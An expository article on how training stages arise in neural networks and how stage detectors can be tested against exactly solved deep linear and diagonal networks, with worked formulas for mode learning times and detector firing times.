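# Testing training-stage detectors on exactly solved neural networks

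## What is a training stage, and why test stage detectors on solved models?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts with small random weights and changes them step by step to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones. A plot of the loss against the number of steps is called the loss curve. On some tasks the curve falls smoothly, while on others it stays flat for a long time, drops over a short span of steps, and then flattens again. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) describes long plateaus followed by "almost stage-like transitions to better performance".

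*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent trained to walk to a piece of cheese on a grid. In about a third of the episodes the cheese was in the top-left corner, and in the rest it could be anywhere. Early in training, the agent moved up and left with equal probability. Later it took a fixed route to the top-left region, passing through the cheese if possible. By the end it walked directly to the cheese. Regret, the gap between the agent's reward and the best achievable reward, fell rapidly with each change of policy.

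A *stage* is a period of training during which the network's function or internal structure stays qualitatively the same. A *stage boundary* is the time when one stage ends and the next begins, according to a stated convention. A *stage detector* is any procedure that takes a training run, or the checkpoints (copies of the weights) saved during it, and returns stage boundaries.

People who work on AI safety want such detectors because a model can change between tests. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, points out that if a capability can appear within a short span of training, tests on a checkpoint from before that span offer little assurance about the finished model. The obvious detector is the slope of the loss curve, but it misses a lot because the loss averages over many skills. For example, when language models form induction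 heads, components that continue a pattern from earlier in the same text, the loss curve shows only a small bump. Other detectors therefore track the score on one chosen skill, group the training examples whose losses fall together, or fit a statistical model with a few hidden states to a set of measurements.

### Where plateaus come from

Most training uses some form of gradient descent. At each step the algorithm computes how steeply the loss changes with each weight, and moves every weight a little way downhill. At a *critical point* all of these slopes are zero, so gradient descent stops there. A critical point can be a *saddle*, where some directions still lead down, like the top of a mountain pass, or it can be the bottom of a valley.

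A network with two weights is enough to show what a saddle does to a loss curve. Suppose the network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the task is to multiply by 3. Take the loss to be ½(3 − ab)². Its slope is −b(3 − ab) with respect to a and −a(3 − ab) with respect to b. When both weights are zero, both slopes are zero and the loss is 4.5. This point is a saddle because setting both weights to 0.1 lowers the loss to about 4.47, while setting one to 0.1 and the other to −0.1 raises it to about 4.53.

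If a run starts at a = b = 0.01, the slopes have size 0.03 and the loss is 4.4997, so the weights and the loss barely change at first. But each weight grows at a rate proportional to the other, so their growth compounds. By the time both weights reach 1, the slopes have size 2 and the loss has fallen to 2. The loss curve has a plateau, then a drop, then a second flat stretch as ab settles at 3.

A *deep linear network* is the same thing with matrices: it multiplies its input by several weight matrices in turn, with no nonlinearity between them. Its task is to make the product of those matrices equal to a target matrix. Take as the target the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). It turns the input (1, 1) into (3, 3), three times as long. It leaves the input (1, −1) as it was. So the matrix splits into two pieces, one that stretches the first direction by 3 and one that stretches the second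 direction by 1:

- the first piece has rows (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 1.5);
- the second piece has rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5).

The pieces add up to the original matrix, and this breakdown is called its *singular value decomposition*. Every matrix has one, though in general a piece takes an input direction to a different output direction. Each piece is a *mode*, and its stretching factor is the *singular value* s. The *mode strength* w is how much of the mode the network has learned so far, and it rises from near 0 to s.

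If the inputs are uncorrelated and equally spread in all directions, and the network keeps the two modes separate, the loss is ½[(3 − w₁)² + (1 − w₂)²]. It starts near 5. The stronger mode grows faster, and once the network has learned it, the loss stays near 0.5 until the weaker mode grows too, then falls to zero. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) plots the same pattern for a network six matrices deep and a target with five modes. The network learns the modes in descending order of singular value, with plateaus in the loss between the drops. This pattern is called *saddle-to-saddle dynamics*. For networks that start from very small weights, *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021) traces the plateaus to the saddles. Training leaves the saddle at the origin and next visits one where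 the network's product matrix contains a single mode.

### How one influential detector places its boundaries

A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, comes with no such list of modes. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for stages using the *local learning coefficient* (LLC), which requires no prior idea of what the network is learning. The LLC roughly measures how many nearby settings of the weights do almost equally well. It is low when there are many such settings and high when the network depends on precise weights, so researchers often read it as a measure of complexity. Nobody can compute the LLC directly for a transformer, so Hoogland and colleagues estimated it by taking noisy steps around each checkpoint and recording how far the loss rose on average.

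That gives a curve of LLC estimates over training. To divide the curve into stages, the method smooths it lightly and computes its slope against the logarithm of the step number, since later changes are slower. It puts a boundary wherever the slope is zero because the curve turns from rising to falling or back. It also puts one where the curve pauses and then continues in the same direction, even if the slope doesn't quite reach zero, as long as the slope at its flattest point is within a chosen tolerance of zero.

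Applied to a small language model with about three million weights, the rule divided 50,000 training steps into five stages.

| Stage ends at step | Change in loss | Change in LLC estimate | What other measurements showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | the model learned which token tends to follow which |
| 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | it began to use word position and learned common short phrases |
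| 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | heads that attend to the previous token formed |
| 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | induction heads formed |
| 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | nothing significant |

During the stage in the third row, the loss hardly moved, but the LLC estimate fell and the network changed internally in a recognisable way. A detector that used only the loss would probably have merged this stage with a neighbouring one.

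The boundaries follow automatically once someone has chosen how closely to space the checkpoints, how much to smooth, whether to differentiate with respect to time or its logarithm, and what tolerance to allow. Hoogland and colleagues state that the result is sensitive to all four choices.

Papers also differ on where they place stage boundaries. Elliott and colleagues call the flat stretches phases and the fast changes transitions. Hoogland and colleagues do roughly the reverse, placing boundaries on the flat parts of the LLC curve and calling the periods of change between them stages. Suppose the loss drops and the LLC jumps at step 100 and again at step 1,000. The first convention puts boundaries at steps 100 and 1,000, while the second puts one somewhere on the flat stretch between them, perhaps near step 300. Both conventions are valid, but anyone who scores the second kind of detector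 against the times of the drops has to convert between them first, or a perfect detector will appear to be off by hundreds of steps.

### Why an ordinary network cannot settle the matter

Hoogland and colleagues used the checks available to them to test whether those five stages are the right ones. They looked for other measurements that changed along with the stages and found some for four of the five. They also repeated the training with five random seeds, and the first four stages appeared every time.

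This is decent evidence that the LLC curve responds to something, but weaker evidence that the boundaries are correct. The search for matching changes began after the boundaries were known, and with enough measurements to choose from, one will probably change near almost any step. Repeating the run guards against chance, but a systematic error would repeat too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* similarly criticizes the LLC evidence in general because researchers have matched transitions to known events after training, but no one has yet predicted a transition before it occurred.

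The difficulty is clearest when two signals disagree. In a second transformer, trained on a regression task, Hoogland and colleagues compared the LLC with statistics of the loss surface's curvature. The curvature statistics showed only one of the four boundaries found with the LLC. Hoogland and colleagues conclude that curvature fails to detect the other three, and they have theoretical grounds for this, because curvature cannot distinguish some kinds of flatness that the LLC can. But the curves alone are equally consistent with the LLC rule having produced three false boundaries. The same problem arises in the last stage of the language model. The rule split that stage in two in three of the five seeds, but the LLC estimates are noisy that late in training, and there is nothing to check the extra boundary against.

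It isn't clear that an ordinary network has one true boundary between stages. On some arithmetic tasks, a network first memorises its training examples and much later, quite suddenly, begins to answer new ones correctly. This is called grokking. Analysis of the weights shows that the part of the network responsible for the general solution grew gradually during the plateau before the jump. Dating the change by behaviour will therefore give a different answer from dating it by structure, even though both measurements are correct.

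One solution is to build a task whose answer the experimenter knows. Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, did this for networks that learn to summarise images without labels. Nobody knows what such a network should have encoded at each checkpoint on natural images, so Kakati generated images from three known factors and measured throughout training how well a simple readout could recover them. In nine of ten standard runs, recovery rose and then fell abruptly. Meanwhile, the loss kept falling and most of the eleven label-free signals under test kept improving, so without the known factors these runs would have looked healthy. The best pairing of a signal with a standard change-detection method, picked with hindsight, raised an alarm within ten epochs of the decline in 9 of 26 cases, and also raised alarms in some runs without a decline.

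Even here, the reference answer is a measurement. Kakati dated each decline by applying a rule to the recovery curve, and settled on the rule after seeing most of the runs. A solved model's answer follows from equations, so it is known before anyone trains a network or runs a detector. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) compares deep linear networks and other solvable cases to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom, which physicists use in much the same way. The drawback is that solved models are simple. According to *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026), exact analyses of staged learning exist mostly for linear networks and an even simpler diagonal kind.

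### Exact times, exact levels and exact coefficients

"Solved" can mean several things, and a detector that passes against one kind of exact answer may never have faced another.

An **exact time** is the moment at which a transition happens. We can calculate exact times for deep linear networks if the training steps are infinitely small, the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the weights start in an arrangement that keeps the modes from interfering with each other. Each mode's strength then follows a known S-shaped curve. The curve is exact but smooth, so we still have to choose by convention which point on it counts as the boundary. Saxe and colleagues used the time at which a mode is half learned when they compared real runs with their formula.

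An **exact level** is the loss at a critical point, where a run can pause. The two-mode target above has four: 5 with nothing learned, 4.5 with only the weak mode learned, 0.5 with only the strong mode learned, and 0 with both learned. A run from small weights pauses near 5 and near 0.5, but passes through 4.5 without pausing because it never learns the weak mode first. The levels therefore show where a run could pause, but not when it will or whether it will pause at all of them.

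The *toy model of superposition* provides a list of this kind for a nonlinear network. The model is a small autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input after passing it through a middle layer that has fewer dimensions than the input has features. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) proves that when the middle layer has two dimensions, the feature vectors form a regular polygon at some critical points. With six features, the pentagon has a loss of 0.06874 and the hexagon 0.04819. A loss plateau at one of those values therefore suggests a particular arrangement of the weights, but no formula gives the time at which training will leave the plateau.

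An **exact coefficient** is the true value of the LLC at a given point. The Hoogland procedure relies on a sampling method that only estimates the LLC, and exact coefficients make it possible to test those estimates. Formulas exist for deep linear networks at their global minima and for some of the polygons in the toy model. *Dead-Direction Signatures* (Shirodkar and Narayanan, 2026), which calls the LLC the established choice for finding developmental stages, uses the linear-network formulas to check estimates against a derived value instead of against another estimator.

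The loss level can change while the coefficient stays the same. Chen and colleagues list a variant of the pentagon in which the sixth feature, the one left out of the polygon, has a small positive bias. Its loss is 0.06180 and its coefficient is 8.5, the same as the hexagon's. If a run went from this pentagon to the hexagon, the loss would fall by about a fifth and the arrangement of the weights would visibly change, but even a perfect estimate of the LLC would not change.

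## When does a deep linear network learn each part of its task?

Saxe and colleagues found a formula for the strength of every mode at every moment of training. It is exact under four assumptions.

The inputs have to be *white*, meaning uncorrelated and equally spread in all directions. The loss then depends only on the difference between the network's product matrix and the target matrix, and an error in one direction raises the loss as much as an equal error in any other.

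Training has to follow *gradient flow*, which is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps. The weights then trace a smooth curve described by a differential equation. A real run with step size 0.001 covers 0.001 units of time per step, so a time of 5 corresponds to about 5,000 steps.

The layers have to start *balanced*. For a network that applies the matrix W₁ and then W₂, this means W₂ᵀW₂ = W₁W₁ᵀ, so both layers contribute equally to each mode. Gradient flow adds the same amount to both sides of this equation, so layers that start balanced stay balanced. Very small random weights nearly satisfy the condition, because both sides, and therefore their difference, are tiny.

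Finally, the layers have to start *aligned* with the target, meaning that each layer passes each mode to the next without mixing it with the others. The product matrix is then diagonal in the target's singular basis. In the general equations for two layers, the two layers' weights for the same mode strengthen each other, while different modes compete for the same hidden units. With an aligned start, every competition term is zero and stays zero throughout training. The survey *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) lists *decoupled*, *spectral* and *training aligned* as other names for such a start.

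An experimenter who knows the target can build initial weights that meet the last two conditions. Ordinary random weights do not meet them exactly, so the actual learning times differ from the predicted ones. The formula does not require small initial weights, but without them there are no plateaus.

### The two-layer solution

Under these assumptions the modes evolve independently, and each behaves like the network with two weights a and b from the previous section. The mode's strength is w = ab and its share of the loss is ½(s − ab)². Gradient flow gives

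da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab).

The quantity a² − b² never changes, since a² and b² both grow at the rate 2ab(s − ab). A balanced mode therefore keeps a = b, and a² = b² = w throughout. By the product rule, w grows at the rate (a² + b²)(s − w), which gives

dw/dt = 2w(s − w).

While w is tiny, the factor s − w is nearly s, so w grows exponentially at rate 2s. As w approaches s, this factor shrinks to zero and growth stops.

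The equation is easiest to solve through the ratio w/(s − w), the learned part of the mode divided by the part still missing. Its logarithm grows at the rate 2(s − w) + 2w = 2s, which is constant. So the ratio grows exactly exponentially from its starting value w₀/(s − w₀), where w₀ is the initial mode strength. Solving for w gives an S-shaped logistic curve:

w(t) = s / [1 + (s/w₀ − 1)e^(−2st)].

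The mode is half learned when the ratio equals 1, which happens at the half-rise time

t½ = (1/2s) ln(s/w₀ − 1).

As a mode grows from 10% to 90% of its final strength, the ratio rises from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81. This takes ln 81/(2s), or about 2.2/s, which doesn't depend on w₀. Starting from smaller weights therefore delays the rise without changing how long it takes.

### Three modes worked through

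If the target is the diagonal matrix with entries 4, 2 and 1, and both layers start as 0.01 times the identity matrix, then every mode starts at w₀ = 0.0001.

| Singular value s | 10% learned | Half learned | 90% learned | Length of the rise | Loss level before the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.05 | 1.32 | 1.60 | 0.55 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 1.93 | 2.48 | 3.03 | 1.10 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 3.51 | 4.61 | 5.70 | 2.20 | 0.5 |

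The loss is ½Σ(s − w)², which equals ½(16 + 4 + 1) = 10.5 when nothing has been learned. Learning the strongest mode removes the 16 and leaves 2.5, and learning the next leaves 0.5. With a step size of 0.001, the half-rise times are at roughly steps 1,325, 2,476 and 4,605.

The curve is exact, but a boundary still needs a convention. For the weakest mode, the candidates spread out like this:

- its strength reaches 10% at time 3.51;
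- its share of the loss has halved at 4.16;
- the loss falls fastest at 4.26, when w = s/3;
- its strength reaches half, and grows fastest, at 4.61;
- its strength reaches 90% at 5.70 and 99% at 6.90.

A detector that marks the steepest point of the loss curve would therefore mark a time 0.35 units before the half-rise time, even when working correctly. Saxe and colleagues used the half-rise time, but they also calculated how long a mode takes to grow from a small strength ε to within ε of s. Because the logistic curve is symmetric about its midpoint, this is exactly twice the half-rise time of a mode starting at ε. Half-rise is a sensible default for two layers because it is also when the mode grows fastest.

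The plateaus are less flat than the table suggests. Between the first two drops, the loss curve is flattest near time 1.75. By then the loss has already fallen to 2.30, and it is still falling at more than a third of the maximum rate it reaches in the second drop. The second mode starts to rise before the network has fully learned the first. On a plot, this looks more like a bend in the curve than a plateau at 2.5.

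### When the jumps become sharp

Smaller initial weights fix this by increasing the time between the rises without making each rise take longer. The natural unit for this effect is ln(1/w₀), the logarithm of the factor by which a mode must grow to reach a strength of 1.

| w₀ | Half-rise times for s = 4, 2, 1 | The same times divided by ln(1/w₀) | Lengths of the rises divided by ln(1/w₀) |
|---|---|---|---|
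| 10⁻⁴ | 1.32, 2.48, 4.61 | 0.144, 0.269, 0.500 | 0.060, 0.119, 0.239 |
| 10⁻¹² | 3.63, 7.08, 13.82 | 0.131, 0.256, 0.500 | 0.020, 0.040, 0.080 |
| 10⁻⁴⁰ | 11.69, 23.20, 46.05 | 0.127, 0.252, 0.500 | 0.006, 0.012, 0.024 |

As w₀ goes to zero, the rescaled half-rise times approach 1/(2s), which is 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2 here. The rescaled rise durations shrink to zero, so the loss curve turns into a staircase. With w₀ = 10⁻¹², the loss at time 5 is 2.499, which confirms the plateau at 2.5.

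The different conventions agree only in the limit of small starting weights, and only in rescaled time. In the original time units, the weakest mode always takes 2.2 units to go from 10% to 90% learned, however small the starting weights are. This gap shrinks only relative to the length of the run. Smaller starting weights give a test cleaner plateaus, and reducing them from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻¹² only triples the training time.

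The stages disappear when the modes start at larger values. If every mode starts at w₀ = 0.5, the half-rise times for s = 4 and s = 2 are 0.24 and 0.27, and the weakest mode is already half learned at the start. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* describes the same contrast for linear networks in general. Runs that start near the origin move along nearly flat stretches with sharp dips, while runs that start far from it converge faster and learn all the singular values together.

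### More than two layers

With L weight matrices, an aligned mode has one weight in each layer. If all of them equal a, the mode's strength is w = a^L. Each weight grows at the rate a^(L−1)(s − w), and the product rule gives, in the notation of Corlouer and colleagues,

dw/dt = L · w^(2(L−1)/L) · (s − w).

For L = 2 this is the earlier equation. The power of w is 4/3 for L = 3 and 3/2 for L = 4. When w is small, a power above 1 makes growth far slower than exponential. At w = 10⁻⁶, for example, w^(4/3) is 10⁻⁸. Growth then speeds up much more abruptly once w reaches a visible size.

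Integrating the equation for small w gives the wait. If each layer's weight for the mode starts at a₀, the mode stays small for a time of about

1 / [(L − 2) · s · a₀^(L−2)]

when L is 3 or more. So the wait grows as a power of 1/a₀, and equally of 1/w₀, where the two-layer wait grows only as a logarithm.

Suppose every layer starts as 0.01 times the identity, as before. The weakest mode, with s = 1, is half learned at time 4.6 in a network with two layers, at 99 with three, and at about 5,000 with four. Making the initial weights ten times smaller adds 2.3 to the two-layer time but multiplies the three-layer time by ten.

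Extra depth also sharpens the stages. In the three-layer network, the half-rise times for s = 4, 2 and 1 are about 24.9, 49.7 and 99.1, while the rises from 10% to 90% last only 0.32, 0.80 and 2.01. At time 37 the loss is 2.4999, a level where the two-layer network starting from the same weights never plateaued. One inconvenience is that the half-rise point is no longer the point of fastest growth, because a three-layer mode grows fastest at w = 4s/7.

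The comparison between depths depends on what stays fixed. Saxe and colleagues fixed the starting strength w₀ of the whole product and increased the depth L. Each layer's weight then starts at w₀^(1/L), which approaches 1 as L grows, so a very deep network doesn't start near the origin. Learning time, measured in gradient-flow time, falls to zero as depth increases. Real training doesn't speed up like this, because the largest step size that keeps training stable shrinks roughly as 1/L. To check the combined effect, they trained linear networks with between 2 and 99 weight matrices on a standard set of handwritten digits. They used aligned starts with w₀ = 0.001 and chose the best step size for each depth. The number of steps to near-complete learning levelled off as depth increased.

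### What mathematicians have proved about the saddles

The formula describes networks with a very particular start. For ordinary small random weights, the saddles explain why the plateaus should be there anyway.

A two-layer network with enough hidden units has a critical point for each subset of modes, where it includes those modes in full and omits the rest. Three modes give eight critical points, with losses 10.5, 10, 8.5, 8, 2.5, 2, 0.5 and 0. All but the last are saddles. At the saddle with loss 2.5, for example, the network contains only the strongest mode, and an unused hidden unit can begin to carry the second. As in the network with two weights, two small weights of the same sign lower the loss, while two of opposite signs raise it.

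The *rank* of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. A training run that starts from small aligned weights passes close to one critical point of each rank, at losses of 10.5, 2.5, 0.5 and 0, and skips the other four.

Jacot and colleagues, in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, asked whether the same happens without the special start. They drew all the weights as independent Gaussian random numbers, multiplied them by a factor α, and let α go to zero. They required neither white inputs nor balanced layers, and allowed a wide class of loss functions. Their theorem covers the path from the origin to the next saddle. The time to leave the origin goes to infinity as α shrinks, but the path converges to a fixed limit if time is measured from the departure. Apart from a rotation of the hidden units, this limit is the path of a network with one unit in each hidden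 layer. Such a network can represent only matrices of rank 1, so training reaches a saddle of rank 1.

The theorem requires one mode to be strictly the strongest at the origin. It holds with probability 1 for up to three weight matrices. For deeper networks, Jacot and colleagues could guarantee only a probability of one half, because they could not rule out that training gets stuck at the origin or at a saddle connected to it. They expect the true probability to be 1. The time to leave the origin is of order ln(1/α) for two layers and α^(−(L−2)) for L > 2 layers, which agrees with the waiting times above. The times differ because of the shape of the loss surface around the origin. For two layers, the surface curves downward in some directions, which gives exponential growth. For deeper networks, all derivatives below the L-th vanish at the origin, so the surface is much flatter.

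After the first saddle, the training run is conjectured to move from saddle to saddle, each of higher rank than the last, until it reaches a global minimum. In one supporting experiment, a four-layer network with 100 units in each hidden layer was trained to fill in the missing entries of a 10 × 10 matrix of rank 3, and its loss curve showed three plateaus.

There are two obstacles to a proof. First, a run could approach the rank-1 saddle from an unlucky direction. In the three-mode example, if the weights for the second mode were exactly zero on arrival, they would stay zero, and the network would learn the weakest mode and stop at a loss of 2. Random initial weights are almost never exactly zero in this way, but training has changed the weights by the time the run reaches the next saddle, so that argument no longer applies. Second, in networks of three or more layers, the loss surface at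 the rank-1 saddle curves upward in the directions the network has already learned and is very flat in the directions it must take to escape, so the analysis of the origin doesn't carry over directly.

*Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists saddle-to-saddle dynamics over the whole of training as an open problem, especially for deeper networks. According to *The Accuracy Well* (2026), there is no sufficiently general account even of how training leaves the origin in networks with three or more layers and Gaussian initial weights. The learning times given for deep networks are therefore exact for aligned starts but are predictions, with good experimental support, for random ones.

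### Networks with a complete list of jump times

Researchers have proved the whole sequence for two simpler kinds of network. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme and Flammarion, 2023) proves it for networks with a single output in which each input i has its own pair of weights, uᵢ and vᵢ. The output is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by the coefficient βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. The model is still ordinary linear regression, but its training dynamics have saddles and plateaus. The inputs may be correlated in almost any way, which the formula of Saxe and colleagues does not allow.

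The initial weights are proportional to a small number α, and time runs in units of ln(1/α). As α goes to zero, the training path becomes a series of rests at saddles with instantaneous jumps between them, and a short algorithm gives every saddle and jump time. For each coefficient, the algorithm adds up the downhill slope of the loss along that coefficient over time. The coefficient is zero while this total lies strictly between −1 and 1. The total measures exponential growth on a logarithmic scale, and at ±1 the coefficient has grown from practically nothing to a visible size. The path then jumps to the point with the lowest loss at which coefficients with a total of 1 are not negative, those with a total of −1 are not positive, and the rest are zero. The slopes are constant during each rest, so the next jump time follows by division.

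A two-input example, close to one that Pesme and Flammarion use, shows how correlation between inputs can affect learning. The average products of the inputs form the matrix with rows (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.1), and the correct coefficients are −0.2 and 2.

1. At the origin the downhill slopes are 0.2 and 0.16. The first total reaches 1 at time 5, and the run jumps to the coefficients (0.2, 0). The first one now has the wrong sign, because the first input is standing in for the second, with which it is correlated.
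2. The second total is at 0.8 by then and rises at 0.12. It reaches 1 at time 6.67, and the run jumps to (0, 1.6). The first coefficient has switched off again.
3. The first total now falls at 0.12 from 1 to −1, which takes until time 23.33. The run then jumps to the correct answer, (−0.2, 2).

The loss falls from 0.14 to 0.12, then to 0.012, then to 0, with a clean stage boundary at each drop. At the second boundary, the network gains one coefficient and drops another, so it is not simply adding one part of its task after another. A detector that counts active modes would register no change there.

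Because the running totals carry over from one saddle to the next, a coefficient that grew invisibly at earlier saddles can become large before one that has a steeper slope now. A run therefore need not leave a saddle in the direction in which the loss surface curves down most steeply. Pesme and Flammarion point out that their algorithm is incompatible with the common belief that it always does.

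When the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, each slope at the origin equals the correct coefficient, learning one coefficient doesn't affect the others, and the jumps happen at 1/|βᵢ|. This is the earlier 1/(2s) in different units, because the product of two weights of size α has size α², and ln(1/α²) is twice ln(1/α). Pesme and Flammarion prove that the jumps still happen near those times when the inputs are nearly uncorrelated and the coefficients differ enough in size.

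The convergence theorem applies to any time interval that excludes the jumps. It gives no convergence rate, so an experimenter can't use it to work out how small α must be for a given accuracy. In the experiments, the agreement quickly worsened after each saddle. A test based on this list should therefore treat the early boundaries as more reliable than the late ones.

The other complete result concerns ordinary two-layer networks. Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, keep white inputs and gradient flow but drop the aligned start. The second layer starts at zero, and the first starts as random perpendicular vectors of length √(2ρ), with ρ small. As ρ goes to zero, the network's product matrix at time r·ln(1/ρ) contains exactly the modes with singular values above 1/(2r), each at full strength, provided there are enough hidden units to hold them.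 In the example with singular values 4, 2 and 1, the threshold is 2.5 at r = 0.2, so the network has learned only the first mode. At r = 0.3 it is about 1.67, and the network has learned the first two. A mode with singular value s jumps from zero to full strength at r = 1/(2s), the same time as with an aligned start. Martin and colleagues present this as a known result from earlier papers and prove it from a closed-form solution.

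A random start can give the same times because the product matrix's singular directions first align with the target's. While the product matrix is still of order ρ, the stronger modes grow faster than the weaker ones, which turns its singular directions toward those of the target. The squared error in the leading direction shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2(s₁ − s₂)t), or e^(−4t) in the example, where s₁ and s₂ are the two largest singular values. The time this alignment takes doesn't depend on ρ, so it is over immediately on the logarithmic clock, and the loss doesn't change while it happens.

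*The Accuracy Well* describes something similar in deeper networks used for classification. A classifier picks the largest of its outputs, so their overall size doesn't matter, and the network can classify inputs as the full target would while its outputs are still microscopic and the loss has not changed. A change of internal structure is enough to define a stage, so the alignment is arguably a stage of its own. A detector that correctly reported it would still be marked wrong, because the list of jump times doesn't include it.

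The list also becomes less useful when singular values lie close together. With w₀ = 10⁻⁴, modes of 1.1 and 1 are half learned at times 4.23 and 4.61, but each takes about two time units to rise, so the loss shows a single drop. Their rises would separate only if w₀ were below about 10⁻²⁰. Martin and colleagues study the limiting case, in which the number of modes grows in proportion to the size of the network and the singular values fill a continuous range. The steps then merge into a front that moves smoothly from the largest singular value to smaller ones. Every mode still has an exact learning time, but the loss curve has no plateaus.

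## When do different detectors fire on a linear network whose answer is known?

A stage detector could track many signals. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the published evidence for transitions in training into four groups: changes in the gradient, in the curvature of the loss, in the path of the weights, and in what the network can do. Its experiments used image classifiers, for which nobody knows the correct stage boundaries. In a deep linear network, the formula for the mode strengths also determines the other signals, so we can calculate when each detector would fire if it measured its signal perfectly.

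The example is the run from the previous section, with two layers, singular values 4, 2 and 1, and an initial strength of 0.0001 for every mode. The modes' half-rise times are 1.32, 2.48 and 4.61, respectively. The firing times below for this run are calculated from the exact solution, not taken from published tests.

### Loss, gradient and curvature

The simplest detector marks the moment when the loss falls fastest. A mode's share of the loss is ½(s − w)², and w grows at the rate 2w(s − w), so this share falls at the rate 2w(s − w)². The derivative of that expression with respect to w is 2(s − w)(s − 3w), which is zero at w = s/3. The ratio w/(s − w) is then ½, and it has to double to reach half-rise. Since the ratio grows exponentially at rate 2s, the detector fires before half-rise by

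ln 2/(2s).

That is 0.09, 0.17 and 0.35 for the three modes, so the detector marks the times 1.24, 2.30 and 4.26. The modes overlap slightly, which shifts these times by less than 0.002.

Another detector tracks the gradient norm, the length of the vector of all the slopes. Under gradient flow, the loss falls at a rate equal to the square of this norm, so the norm peaks exactly when the loss falls fastest.

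A third option is curvature, which is negative in directions where the loss surface bends downward and positive where it bends upward. For the loss ½(s − ab)², the second derivatives are b² with respect to a, a² with respect to b, and 2ab − s for the mixed term. In the direction where both weights grow equally, they combine to

w + (2w − s) = 3w − s.

This is close to −s when the run leaves the saddle and 2s when the network has learned the mode. It changes sign at w = s/3, the same point as before.

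The three detectors agree because, under gradient flow in any network with a smooth loss, the gradient grows while the curvature in the direction of travel is negative and shrinks once it is positive. They therefore measure the same thing, so their agreement about a boundary in an ordinary network is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent measurements would be.

Li, Jiao and colleagues (2016) saw something close to this in practice in *Demystifying ResNet*. They started near a saddle and trained a linear residual network, in which each pair of layers adds its output to its own input. The gradient peaked while the share of negative eigenvalues was dropping sharply. Each eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss surface along one principal direction.

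Counting negative eigenvalues is a less precise detector than following the curvature in one direction. With three hidden units, the three-mode network has 18 weights, and the four critical points that the run passes have 9, 4, 1 and 0 negative eigenvalues. Five negative eigenvalues disappear during the first rise, but at different times. Three change sign when the strongest mode reaches strengths of about 1, 1.33 and 2, and the other two gradually approach zero as that mode's strength approaches 4. The time recorded for the drop therefore depends on how small an eigenvalue has to be before the detector stops counting it.

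The gradient norm can also mark the plateaus instead of the drops. Boyd-Meredith, Holobetz and Saxe (2025), in *Stage-like Emergence of Task Strategies in Animals and in Neural Networks*, trained a small network on a task that mice learn in stages. They took a falling gradient norm as a sign that the network was approaching a saddle and a rising one as a sign that it was escaping. Their toy example was two linear neurons in series learning to copy their input. This network has a saddle where both weights are zero, and the gradient norm dipped as the loss fell more slowly near it. This confirms that the signal responds to a known saddle, but the test is weak because it covers only one saddle and reports no timing error.

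In the three-mode run, the gradient has local minima between the rises, at about times 1.74 and 3.27. A detector that places its boundaries on flat stretches, as Hoogland and colleagues do with the LLC curve, should place them at those times.

The choice of axes also affects when a detector fires. If the detector takes the slope against the logarithm of time, the steepest points of the loss curve move later by 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08. Taking the logarithm of the loss has a larger effect. The first two drops are then steepest at 1.32 and 2.48, almost exactly at half-rise, though this depends on how much loss the remaining modes contribute. The third drop has no steepest point, because the loss eventually shrinks by the same factor in every unit of time. A detector that looks for a peak in the slope of the log loss would therefore miss the last boundary, even with perfect data.

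### Rank

Because the network learns one mode after another, a detector can track its progress with the *numerical rank* of the product matrix, which is the number of singular values above a threshold τ. The exact rank is no use for this, because all three singular values are nonzero from the start and the rank is therefore always 3. A mode with final strength s crosses the threshold ln(s/τ − 1)/(2s) before its half-rise. With τ = 0.1, the count goes up at times 0.87, 1.74 and 3.51. When it first goes up, the strongest mode has reached only 2.5% of its final strength. A higher threshold would make the detector fire later, and one above 1 would miss the weakest mode altogether, but the theory does not determine which value to use.

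The *effective rank* does not require a cut-off on individual singular values. It is e raised to the entropy of the fractions obtained by dividing each singular value by the sum of all of them. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) notes that a matrix with k equal nonzero singular values has an effective rank of k. If the k values are unequal, the effective rank is lower. For example, a matrix with singular values 4, 2 and 1 has an effective rank of 2.60.

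In the three-mode run, the effective rank starts at 3 because the modes all start equally strong. It falls as the strongest mode outgrows the others, passing 2.5 at time 0.24 and 1.5 at time 0.59, when the loss has dropped by less than half a percent. It reaches its lowest value, 1.06, at about time 1.34, then rises past 1.5 at time 2.27 and past 2.5 at time 5.18.

A detector that fires when the effective rank rises past 1.5 and 2.5 therefore misses the first mode, fires early for the second, and fires late for the third. If it also fires when the effective rank falls past these thresholds, it adds two boundaries before the first mode has visibly started to grow.

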